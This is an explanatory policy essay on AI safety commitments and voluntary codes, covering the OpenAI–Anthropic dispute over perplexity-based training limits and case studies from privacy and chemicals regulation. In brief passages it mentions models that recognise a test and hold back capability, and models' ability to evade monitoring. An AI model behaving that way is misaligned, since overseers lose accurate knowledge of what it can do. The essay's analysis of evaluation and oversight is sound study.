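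A test's result can depend heavily on how much effort the testers put in. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that can complete more than half of a set of dangerous tasks, and its new model has a 20% chance of completing each task on a single attempt. If the testers allow one attempt per task, the model completes about 20% of the tasks and the company doesn't have to add the safeguards. If they allow ten independent attempts, it completes about 89% (1 − 0.8^10) and the company does. A promise that doesn't specify the number of attempts permits either test, even though an attacker can try as often as they like.

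Developers can also choose which tests to use. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. Those working in industry said their companies based safety decisions on internal evaluations rather than published benchmarks. These evaluations drew on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. One interviewee thought companies often publicised safety benchmarks for PR, and that a good score mainly let a company say "oh, my product is okay".

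The companies may well have good reasons to use internal tests. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, and a company's logs show how people use its product. But outsiders can't inspect an internal test or tell whether it got easier from one model to the next. Five interviews can't show how common the practice is, and these interviewees worked on problems such as bias, toxicity and mental health, not on weapons or loss of control.

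Li and colleagues also found that benchmark builders disagreed about what to do when labellers could not agree on which answers were harmful. Some treated disagreement as an error to eliminate through training and repeated labelling, while others thought it reflected real differences of opinion about safety. A company that writes its own test has to settle such questions privately. If it leaves out every answer its labellers disagree on, it will test its model only on the clear cases.

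### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that would leave less to judgement. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss: a token contributes 0.69 if p is 0.5, but 0.11 if p is 0.9. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called "log-perplexity".

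The measure applies to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki proposed that developers commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not go past a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

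Pachocki published OpenAI's own pretraining loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, although this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Outsiders had little idea of the acceleration before, so the disclosure was valuable whether or not the proposed limit is a good one.

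But OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, which other developers do not have. In the commentary *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) supports publishing the figures but notes that developers also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare or regulate. Suppose two models give the same probability to a passage, so that each has a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72. The second model appears much closer to a limit of 0.70, even though it predicts the passage no better.

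Davidmanheim thinks this would disadvantage Anthropic, because its models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the difference was easy to adjust for. They are right that it can be fixed, for example by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. Davidmanheim's complaint was that a company proposing a common rule should not leave others to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

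Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

One is that loss does not register what a model learns after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems, and its abilities can improve greatly while its loss stays the same. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports:

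| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. The developer would gain by making its model look less capable, much as the German banks gained by making their loans look safer. Such gaming would also be hard to catch, since training methods change all the time for legitimate reasons.

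The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

In a discussion below the post, Davidmanheim agreed that a developer could easily sabotage its score on a particular dataset, but thought perplexity was still harder to game than most plausible alternatives. Pachocki's proposal also mentions "other measurements", and a limit that combined loss with a test of the finished model would have caught o3.

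Kaplan would track the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures cover more of what matters, but developers could influence them too. A capability score depends on how hard the testers try, and a model that recognises a test may not show everything it can do. The scores in Kaplan's comparison are Anthropic's own measurements of a competitor's models. Both proposals come from companies the limits would bind, and each company knows better than anyone how its own models would score. That doesn't show that either proposal is self-serving, and Pachocki and Kaplan both published information their companies could have kept secret.

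Kaplan also wants independent auditors inside the companies to check the figures. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Such evaluators could measure a model's loss on text its developer had never seen, which would prevent the developer from sabotaging its score on a known dataset. They could count the loss per character so that the choice of tokens made no difference. To detect a change in training that raised the loss on all text, they would also need to see how the company had trained the model and what alternatives it had tried.

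## What happens when firms can refuse to sign or walk out

OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity would apply only to developers that agreed to them, and Anthropic has already objected to basing a limit on that measure. Every voluntary code needs signatures, so each company can offer to sign in return for weaker terms. Critics such as privacy groups have much less leverage, because if they leave the talks, the companies can usually finish the code without them.

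### What a company gives up by refusing

A company's leverage depends on what it would face if there were no code. Suppose following a code would cost the company C, and signing would bring it benefits worth B, such as good publicity. Without a code, the government will, with probability p, pass a law costing the company L. The company is better off with the code if C − B is less than pL, so it will accept a code costing up to B + pL. The table assumes B is €2 million and L is €40 million.

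| Without a code | Chance of a law | Expected cost of the law | Costliest code the company will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government has no plans to legislate | 0% | €0 | €2 million |
| Legislators are considering a law | 25% | €10 million | €12 million |
| Legislators are certain to pass the law | 100% | €40 million | €42 million |

If the drafters want a code that would cost the company €10 million, the company can credibly refuse in the first case until they cut that cost to €2 million. In the other two cases it may still ask for concessions, but a threat to leave would be a bluff. When a code depends on every large company taking part, it can be only as strict as the most reluctant one will accept.

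The model treats the chance of a law as fixed, but legislators may hold off while talks continue. In that case, a company can gain by continuing to negotiate without ever agreeing to anything.

Legal scholars use the term "penalty default" for a rule that applies if the parties fail to agree and that at least one of them dislikes enough to negotiate seriously.

### Facial recognition in the United States

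In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, began talks on a voluntary code for companies that use facial recognition. Technology companies, trade associations, consumer groups and academics took part. The code was supposed to apply the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, principles that the Obama administration had proposed but Congress had not enacted.

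The main dispute was about consent. According to Next TV's *NTIA Stakeholders Face Facial Recognition Decisions*, participants going into a June 2015 meeting still had to decide whether to allow or disallow facial recognition by default, and whether to make an exception for preventing fraud and theft.

Days later, all nine privacy advocates who had taken part throughout walked out, after 16 months and, by The Intercept's (2015) count, a dozen meetings. In a joint statement (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2015), they said that industry representatives could not agree on a single concrete situation in which a company should need permission. The advocates had asked them to accept at least that a company should not identify people by name as they walked down a public street if those people had never heard of the company.

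Many companies were already doing more than this. Laws in Illinois and Texas, which covered about one in eight Americans, required informed consent. Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown Law, one of the nine, said that most leading companies turned facial recognition on only if customers chose it, because of state laws and "good business sense". He complained in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* that the trade associations' position was less protective than that of the companies they represented. An association may have to defend its least willing member, or its members may want to keep their options open. Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America wrote in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* (2015) that companies had no incentive to accept anything that might constrain "their current or future business practices".

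The talks continued. NetChoice, an e-commerce trade association, hoped the groups would return but said their absence "won't stop us", according to a news story republished by Consumer Watchdog (2015). A year later the remaining participants agreed on best practices. The Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) criticized them as offering little guidance for businesses and "no real protection for individuals".

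The group that gave that verdict had walked out and had reason to feel vindicated. By leaving, the advocates gave up the chance to argue over the final wording, but they had already spent 16 months failing to win agreement on what they saw as the bare minimum. Their departure also made it harder to present the result as a compromise. Bedoya said that without consumer groups it would be an "industry" process.

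Kaminski (2016), in *When the Default Is No Penalty*, blames the lack of a penalty for failing to agree. The United States had little federal privacy law and little enforcement, so companies had no strong reason to share their expertise or accept limits. Kaminski thinks the problem is worst for new technologies, which the NTIA had chosen to discuss. Companies may even have seen the code as the penalty, because signing one creates a legal risk that refusing does not. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can take action against a company that breaks a public promise. In the model, B would then be negative, and a company that expected no law would reject even a code that cost nothing to follow.

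### Do Not Track

Do Not Track is a browser setting that sends websites a request not to track the user. It has no effect unless the website's operator chooses to comply. In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, set up a group to define the signal and decide how websites should respond to it. The FTC had supported the idea but had not made it a rule.

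The group included browser makers, advertising companies, privacy advocates and academics. Tene and Hughes (2014), in *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, counted 99 participants from 42 organisations, plus seven invited experts who paid no fee. Large companies paid more than $68,000 to take part, and large charities $7,900. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher and privacy advocate, thought advertisers had brought in as many people as possible to make it very hard for the group to agree on anything the advertisers opposed.

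The participants could not agree on what "tracking" meant. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), which runs the advertising industry's own privacy programme, proposed a narrow definition. Under it, companies would have faced limits on keeping the addresses of specific pages a person visited, but could have kept collecting and using that person's presumed interests, such as travel, according to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013). The group's co-chairs rejected the proposal in July 2013 and kept their own draft.

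By September both Mayer and the DAA had left. In the DAA's resignation letter, Mastria (2013) complained that after two years the group had still not defined tracking or the harm it wanted to prevent, and accused a co-chair of discarding the agreed procedure. Mayer had also complained about the procedure, so the DAA's objection to it was more than an excuse from the losing side. The DAA announced that it would convene its own forum.

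The W3C continued without them for more than five years. It closed the group on 17 January 2019 because "adoption has not proceeded", as Jia (2019) wrote in the official notice. Apple removed the setting from Safari the following month.

The co-chairs refused to loosen the text, but users gained almost nothing. A threat to leave can weaken a code if the drafters give in, or if they refuse and companies ignore the code. Comparing only the drafts would miss the second case.

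Tene and Hughes interviewed participants and officials who had run similar talks. They concluded that companies lost nothing by stalling because no regulation would follow if the group failed. Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, told them that industry benefited most if the talks produced nothing, since companies could keep tracking people in the meantime. Tene and Hughes recommend holding such talks under the threat of formal rulemaking, which would reduce the incentive to stall.

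Besides the missing threat, the talks suffered from a lack of clear rules for deciding when the group had reached consensus. Everyone Tene and Hughes interviewed described Microsoft's decision in August 2012 to switch Do Not Track on by default in Internet Explorer as a disaster for the talks. Advertisers had been prepared to negotiate over a setting that most people would never touch. Once a major browser turned it on for everyone, agreeing to honour it became far more expensive. The University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020) warns against simply blaming advertisers, because many news sites depend on advertising revenue.

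The best evidence that the fallback mattered is that both sides changed their behaviour when it changed. Mayer recalled hints of concessions from the advertising industry when it looked as if browser makers would block tracking themselves, and concessions from advocates when Microsoft's decision endangered the talks. An earlier self-regulatory body, the Network Advertising Initiative, showed a similar pattern. It was down to two members by 2003, when the FTC had lost interest in regulating privacy, and did not update its standards until 2008, when the FTC's interest increased, according to the World Privacy Forum (2011). The forum is an advocacy group and was arguing against self-regulation, but the dates fit the model well.

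### When regulators rejected industry's draft

European regulators got a better result on radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, small chips that businesses attach to goods and cards so that a scanner can identify them at a distance. A tag that stays active after purchase could let someone track the person carrying it. In May 2009 the European Commission recommended that industry write a framework for assessing these privacy risks and submit it for endorsement to the Article 29 Working Party, a body of national data protection authorities.

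Industry delivered a draft on 31 March 2010, and in July the Working Party declined to endorse it. As the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 9/2011 on the revised Industry Proposal* (2011) recounts, the draft had three critical gaps:

- it had no clearly defined method for assessing risk;
- it did not consider tags that people carried away from the place where a company used them;
- it did not explicitly address the Commission's principle that shops should deactivate tags at the point of sale.

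The first gap was that nothing in the draft explicitly required a company to identify the privacy risks of its own system, according to EDRi's *ENDitorial* (2010). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, could only make suggestions. It had recommended a structured risk method while industry was writing the draft, but industry had not adopted it. The Working Party, which could withhold its endorsement, and the EU's network security agency then asked for much the same thing, and industry added it.

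The revised framework of January 2011 required an assessment whenever people were likely to carry the tags. Companies had to describe the system, identify the risks and their likelihood, choose controls, and document any remaining risks. They also had to consider what third parties might do with the tags. The Working Party endorsed this version on 11 February 2011.

The authorities did not get everything they wanted. They thought the framework would put many systems in too low a category, because a unique number on a tag that someone carries is already personal data. They endorsed it anyway and expected to adjust it with experience. A shop could also leave tags active if its own assessment found no likely threat to privacy, so companies still made this important decision themselves.

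Industry had good reason to return with a better draft. EU data protection law already applied to companies that handled personal data, so without an endorsed framework they would have had the same legal duties and less certainty about how to meet them. But the RFID framework also required less of companies than the American advocates had sought. Companies had to assess and reduce risks, whereas a strict Do Not Track standard would have threatened the way many websites made money. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of the regulators' veto. It also concerns only the text, and a stronger text does not show that companies carried out better assessments.

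A legal backstop also doesn't guarantee that companies will write a code. EU law had let industries submit privacy codes for official approval since 1995, but Tene and Hughes found that in nearly twenty years they had submitted only one, on direct marketing, to regulators at the European level. A company that has to obey the law anyway may see little point in negotiating a second document.

### Signing without complying: Responsible Care

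A company that dislikes a code can sign it and change very little instead of openly refusing. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-studied example. The US trade association adopted it in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and made stricter laws more likely. Members had to commit to codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport.

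*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the programme using public data on toxic releases. It found no evidence that members reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies, and some evidence that they did so more slowly. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that companies choose whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

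King and Lenox attribute the poor results to the absence of explicit sanctions, which let companies benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. But in a companion paper, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that membership substantially reduced accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion is expensive for the company itself, while routine pollution mostly harms its neighbours.

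In the mid-2000s the association began requiring members to have their management systems certified by outside auditors. Both pollution studies end before that, so they don't show whether certification improved the programme. Certification also makes membership more expensive, and stricter checking may lead some members to leave if they would face nothing worse outside the programme.

### How far the AI Act weakens the threat

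Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU code, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed the safety and security chapter but objected to other parts, particularly the copyright provisions. Neither decision stopped the code. The text was already final, most other leading Western developers signed, and the Act's duties applied to Meta and xAI anyway.

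A company covered by the Act therefore still has to prove compliance if it refuses to sign the code, but without the predictability and lighter administrative work that the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) promised signatories.

Refusing also became riskier on 2 August 2026, when the Act's rules on AI models became enforceable (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Act allows fines on model providers of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

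Suppose following the code would cost such a company €30 million, and proving compliance in its own way €20 million. Until the Commission can impose fines, refusing to sign saves the company €10 million. Once it can, suppose refusing adds a 1% chance of the maximum fine, with an expected cost of €30 million. Refusing then costs €50 million in total, so the company should sign. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 1%. Because refusing to sign is not an offence, a company with a sound alternative might add nothing to its risk. If companies expect political pressure to keep the Commission from fining anyone, their threat to refuse becomes almost as credible as it was before fines were possible.

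Companies also keep some leverage despite the fines, because the AI Office wants their signatures. The office can check many signatories against one text, whereas each company outside the code may present a different method that the office's small staff has to evaluate from scratch. The office could manage one refusal, but if five of the largest developers threatened to refuse together, it would have a strong practical reason to compromise. The Commission could respond by imposing common rules, but it would need much of the same industry knowledge to write them.

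The law is also a vague fallback. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but unlike the code, it does not specify how many outside evaluators they need or how often they must review their safety policies. If the AI Office accepts a weaker method from a company that did not sign, such as Meta, signatories will ask why they should do more, and the next edition of the code may require less.

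The fallback can change too. In July 2026 the legislature took away the Commission's power to give a code general validity, a power that could have made refusing to sign largely pointless. Companies can also lobby for softer duties in the Act itself. Or they can delay releasing a model in Europe, which puts pressure on governments in a way refusing to sign a code does not.

xAI's partial signature has mixed effects. Because companies can sign one chapter at a time, a dispute over copyright did not cost the safety chapter a signatory. But a company can also accept the parts it finds cheap and refuse the expensive ones, so the drafters cannot easily offer a concession in one chapter in return for a firm duty in another.

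Meta and xAI made their choices a year before the Commission could fine anyone. When the AI Office invites companies to sign a revised edition, the two companies will decide for the first time under rules that it can enforce. If the office drops a duty that one of them opposed, even though it has no new evidence against that duty, and the company then signs, its refusal will probably have worked.

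## How interpretation shifts after the text is fixed, and who has corrected it

A company that signs the EU code still has good reason to care how the AI Office interprets it, because the company needs to know what the text means long before the next review, which takes place every two years.

Suppose a company asks how many outside evaluators make up the "adequate number" that the code requires after a model's release, and the AI Office answers that two will normally do. A company that had planned on five can now drop three, even though the code's wording hasn't changed. Templates can have a similar effect. If the official form for a safety report has a box for test results but none for the number of attempts the testers made, many companies will stop reporting that number. Enforcement priorities can matter even more, because companies can ignore a duty with little risk in a year when the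 regulator has decided not to check it.

Regulators have to interpret the text because a word like "adequate" has no numerical meaning until someone decides on one, and a company acting in good faith wants the answer before it spends the money. The regulator's answer may be stricter than companies hoped, but an outsider tracing the change still has to find it, date it, establish what companies did before it, and judge whether the text supports it.

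The European Commission will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, so for them an interpretation of the code is nearly an interpretation of the law. The best-documented cases of official interpretations that others later overturned come from chemicals and data protection.

### What to weigh when a bicycle has a toxic grip

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, applies to manufactured objects, which it calls articles. If an article contains more than 0.1% by weight of a listed "substance of very high concern", such as one that causes cancer, its supplier must tell business customers and any consumer who asks. Producers and importers must also notify the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) if the amount of the substance in those articles totals more than a tonne a year.

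The law does not specify which article to weigh when one is part of another, as a grip is part of a bicycle. Official guidance for companies was to use the weight of the whole product.

An example from the Belgian, German, Danish, French, Norwegian and Swedish authorities' *Guidance for Suppliers of Articles* (2013) illustrates the effect. A pair of plastic grips weighs 70 grams and contains 14 grams of DEHP, a softener on the list. The manufacturer fits identical grips to two bicycles, one weighing 13 kilograms and the other 16.

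| What the customer buys | DEHP as a share of the whole purchase | Duty to inform, by whole product | Duty to inform, by component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grips as spare parts | 14 ÷ 70 = 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Lighter bicycle | 14 ÷ 13,000 = 0.108% | Yes | Yes |
| Heavier bicycle | 14 ÷ 16,000 = 0.0875% | No | Yes |

The rider's hands touch the same plastic in all three cases, but under the whole-product reading the duty disappeared once the bicycle weighed 14 kilograms. A manufacturer could therefore escape it by fitting a heavier frame. The 16-kilogram bicycle could contain up to 16 grams of DEHP before anyone had to disclose it. If the threshold applied to the grips alone, the limit would be 0.07 grams, less than 1/200 of that amount. An importer of 100,000 of the heavier bicycles a year would also bring 1.4 tonnes of DEHP into the EU without having to notify ECHA.

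National authorities disagreed about the 0.1% threshold from the start. The preface to ECHA's *Guidance on requirements for substances in articles* (2008) records that they failed to reach consensus in December 2007. A majority endorsed the text, and ECHA published it in May 2008 with the support of most of its management board. Austria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany and Sweden dissented in writing, and ECHA added references to the dissent in the relevant parts of the guidance. Industry and non-governmental organisations had taken part in the drafting.

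In February 2011 the Commission sent member states a note saying that the threshold applied to the whole product, and a second edition in April kept that reading. France responded in June with a notice telling companies that it would apply the threshold to each component. Two French trade federations, representing retailers and DIY stores, challenged the notice in France's highest administrative court, which asked the EU Court of Justice to interpret the law.

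The federations' best argument was cost. They estimated that testing a shoe as a whole cost €2,200 to €2,400, compared with €22,800 for testing all its components. The Commission added that importers often could not get the information from suppliers outside the EU, some of whom treated it as a trade secret.

Advocate General Juliane Kokott, whose job was to give the judges an independent opinion before they ruled, doubted that the whole-product reading would save importers money. *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott delivered on 12 February 2015* (Kokott, 2015) notes that ECHA had proposed having importers first determine the concentration in every component and then calculate the figure for the whole product. This would save nothing and even add work, because an importer who knows only that a bicycle's grips exceed 0.1% could otherwise pass that on without knowing the exact concentration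 or the bicycle's weight. The whole-product reading saved money only if importers made estimates instead. At the hearing the Commission proposed allowing estimates in clear cases, although nothing in the guidance provided for them. The reading that narrowed the duty therefore also depended, in practice, on a lower standard of proof.

Kokott also rejected the suggestion that the guidance settled the matter. ECHA has some discretion over complex scientific facts, but this was a question of what the law meant, and only the Court can give a binding answer to that.

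The Court rejected the whole-product reading on 10 September 2015. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Articles incorporated as components of a complex product must be notified* (2015), the legal definition of an article makes no exception for objects inside other objects, so the threshold applies to each component separately. Among the dissenting countries, France and Germany had also wanted manufacturers to notify ECHA about components they bought from others, but the Court left that duty with whoever made or imported the component. The bicycle manufacturer still has to tell its customers about the grips.

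ECHA (2015) announced within three weeks of the judgment that it would correct its guidance in two stages. It removed the parts that contradicted the judgment in December 2015 and published a full revision, with a new bicycle example, in June 2017. The version history in ECHA's *Guidance on requirements for substances in articles* (2017) records what changed and why. Industry continued to contest the guidance after the court had rejected its reading of the law. Orgalime, the engineering industry's trade association, warned in its *Comments on draft ECHA REACH Guidance on Requirements for Substances in Articles* that the new draft would make "a proportionate and workable implementation" impossible for its members, particularly small companies.

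For more than seven years, official guidance required less of companies than the law did. That is loosening, but the evidence does not establish capture. The Commission's position did favour industry, as the safety magazine ISHN said. But the legislation was ambiguous, most governments agreed with the Commission, and nothing in the record of the case shows that companies persuaded the Commission or those governments to adopt the reading. The guidance also did not drift in the usual sense, because the reading was already in the first edition and did not gradually weaken.

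The correction depended on governments that disagreed openly and could enforce their own view, and on a lawsuit by retailers that preferred the weaker reading. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had long demanded the strict reading, according to its *EU Court ruled for stricter interpretation of REACH chemicals regulation* (2015), but the retailers brought the case, and they lost.

### Facebook's contract with its users

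The data protection case began on 25 May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. A company that handles personal data must have one of six legal grounds for doing so. One is consent, which people must be free to refuse and able to withdraw. Another covers data that a company needs to perform a contract, such as a customer's delivery address.

Facebook chose contract as its legal basis for personalised advertising. Its new terms of service promised a personalised service that included the advertisements, so on Facebook's reading, users who accepted the terms had agreed to receive them as part of the contract. Users who objected could only leave, whereas they could have refused consent and kept their accounts.

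On the same day, noyb, a Vienna-based privacy group, filed complaints arguing that this was forced consent under another name. Ireland's Data Protection Commission handled the case against Facebook because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin.

Meanwhile, Europe's data protection authorities were writing joint guidelines on when a company could rely on a contract, working through the European Data Protection Board, which had replaced the Article 29 Working Party. In the final guidelines of October 2019, the Board said that online services generally do not need behavioural advertising to perform a contract with their users.

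In December 2021 noyb published documents from the drafting of those guidelines, including the Irish regulator's input. It accused the regulator of lobbying the other authorities for wording that would have made Facebook's approach legal, and said they had refused.

The documents can't fully support the accusation. Authorities are supposed to argue over a joint draft, and their comments show what position they took, not whether a company persuaded them to take it. The Irish regulator also defended the same position in public. When it announced its final decisions in January 2023, it said that Facebook and Instagram appeared to be based on a personalised service that included personalised advertising. It considered this central to the bargain users made when they accepted the terms.

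This is a fair description of Facebook's business, but it has an obvious weakness as a reading of the law, because the company writes the terms. If a use of data counts as necessary whenever the contract promises it, a company can make almost any use necessary by adding a sentence to its terms. Users then lose the right to refuse, which they would have had if the company had relied on consent.

The Irish regulator's draft decision on Facebook, which noyb published in October 2021, accepted the contract ground. It proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million because the company had not explained clearly enough what it was doing. The GDPR requires a lead regulator to share such drafts with the other authorities concerned. By the Irish regulator's count, ten of 47 objected to more than the size of the fine, chiefly to the contract ground. The regulators could not agree, so the dispute went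 to the board.

On 5 December 2022 the board adopted binding decisions on Facebook and Instagram that rejected the contract ground for behavioural advertising and required much higher fines. The Irish regulator then fined Meta, which owns both services, €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram. The board had also instructed the regulator to open a wider investigation. The regulator challenged that instruction in court and lost in January 2025.

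Users did not immediately get a right to refuse. In April 2023 Meta switched to another legal ground, its own "legitimate interests". The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument too in July, in a case that began with the German competition authority. In November 2023, five and a half years after the first complaint, Meta began asking for consent, with a paid subscription as the alternative.

The joint guidelines had been strict all along. Anyone who read only their text would have thought the rule was still being applied strictly, but the regulator responsible for applying it to Facebook interpreted it more leniently. The other authorities could correct this because the GDPR entitled them to see the draft decision, object to it and vote.

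### The AI Office and the Signatory Taskforce

Fewer bodies can correct how the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models are interpreted. The AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce them, and the Commission acts through the AI Office. A national authority could object to the AI Office's reading, but it could not apply its own reading to developers the way France intended to with chemicals. No board of fellow regulators can overrule the office in an individual case. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) describes the AI Board, the Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel as governance bodies under the Act, but their roles are mainly advisory.

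Much of the discussion about what the EU code means takes place in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The European Commission publishes the Taskforce's vademecum, or handbook, with the rules of procedure and a list of members. Only signatories can join, and most have, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI* (Werner, 2026). Meta has no seat because it did not sign the code. Rightsholders, civil society groups, independent evaluators and companies that build on other companies' models also have no seat unless they provide a model and sign the code themselves.

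Formal consultations still apply as a safeguard, and the AI Office cannot use a taskforce discussion to replace consulting other people about a new edition of the code. But the safeguard works only if someone recognises that a change is large enough to need a consultation, and an answer to a signatory's question may never look large enough.

CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) lists three main subjects from the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026. The AI Office explained how companies could use information about real-world use of their models to monitor risks after release. It also went through the copyright duties on web crawlers and gave its view of "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety frameworks. These clauses concern what a company may do when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model.

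The AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Whether this loosened the code depends on what the code meant before. The safety chapter commits signatories to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If that commitment rules out exceptions based on what competitors do, the AI Office created one. But the chapter also lets companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and a company could have written a much broader exception into those criteria. On that reading, the AI Office added a limit.

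Even the subject of the discussion is slightly unclear. In CADE's first summary, the clauses are about a company advancing its model's capabilities in response to a competitor. In its second, *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, they are about a company changing its safety approach. Advancing capabilities under the same safeguards is different from relaxing those safeguards, and an outsider would need the AI Office's exact words to know which it meant. Both summaries give the AI Office's position but not what any signatory asked for, so readers cannot tell from them whether the office had moved toward the companies or away from them.

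The copyright discussion is easier to assess. According to the second summary, signatories have to publish information about their crawlers and how these respect rightsholders' opt-outs, and offer affected rightsholders automatic notice of any changes to that information. The final copyright chapter requires the same things, so the AI Office appears to have repeated the duty without weakening it. Rightsholders, who would be the first to notice a weaker version, were not members of the group that discussed the duty.

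The AI Office also works out what the code means outside the taskforce. It held a workshop on what makes an external evaluator qualified and independent, and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to contribute to another workshop, on "embedded" evaluations of the most advanced models. Outsiders can therefore influence some of the most important questions of interpretation. But they depend on the AI Office to choose a subject and invite them, while signatories have a standing group with its own rules and members.

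### Information requests and the report on Commitment 8

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The requests went to providers of these models, and those whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions under Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes supervision before then as "very cooperative" and takes the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to be ready. This account comes from the companies' side, but it is useful because such requests are not usually public.

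Regulators also interpret the rules through the information they request. A company will prepare carefully for the questions a regulator asks and may neglect those it leaves out. If the AI Office asks only whether an outside evaluator tested a model, the company can say yes after almost any test. It would need a much better test if the office also asked how long the evaluator had and which safeguards were switched off. If the office sends the same questions every year, they could become the standard that companies actually work to.

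The AI Office also launched a complaints tool, a channel for companies that build on the models and a whistleblower tool. The safety chapter's drafters had recommended something similar to the whistleblower tool. It makes checking stricter by giving the office information that does not come through a company's compliance department, but it does not replace a commitment not to retaliate.

On 28 October the Commission published a report on one part of the code, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It concerns Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, and asks how to interpret the commitment and what companies should prioritise. Measure 8.1 requires a company to assign four responsibilities:

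- risk oversight;
- risk ownership;
- support and monitoring;
- assurance.

Measure 8.2 requires that the people who hold these responsibilities have adequate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 is about a healthy risk culture.

The report uses the ordinary methods of legal interpretation, examining each measure's wording, the surrounding text and related law, and the measure's purpose. It then compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries. It also applies two general principles of EU law that can conflict. Proportionality means that a duty should not burden companies more than its purpose requires, so a smaller developer could cite it to let one person hold several responsibilities. *Effet utile* favours the reading that makes a rule effective, and a critic could cite it to insist that nobody should check their own work.

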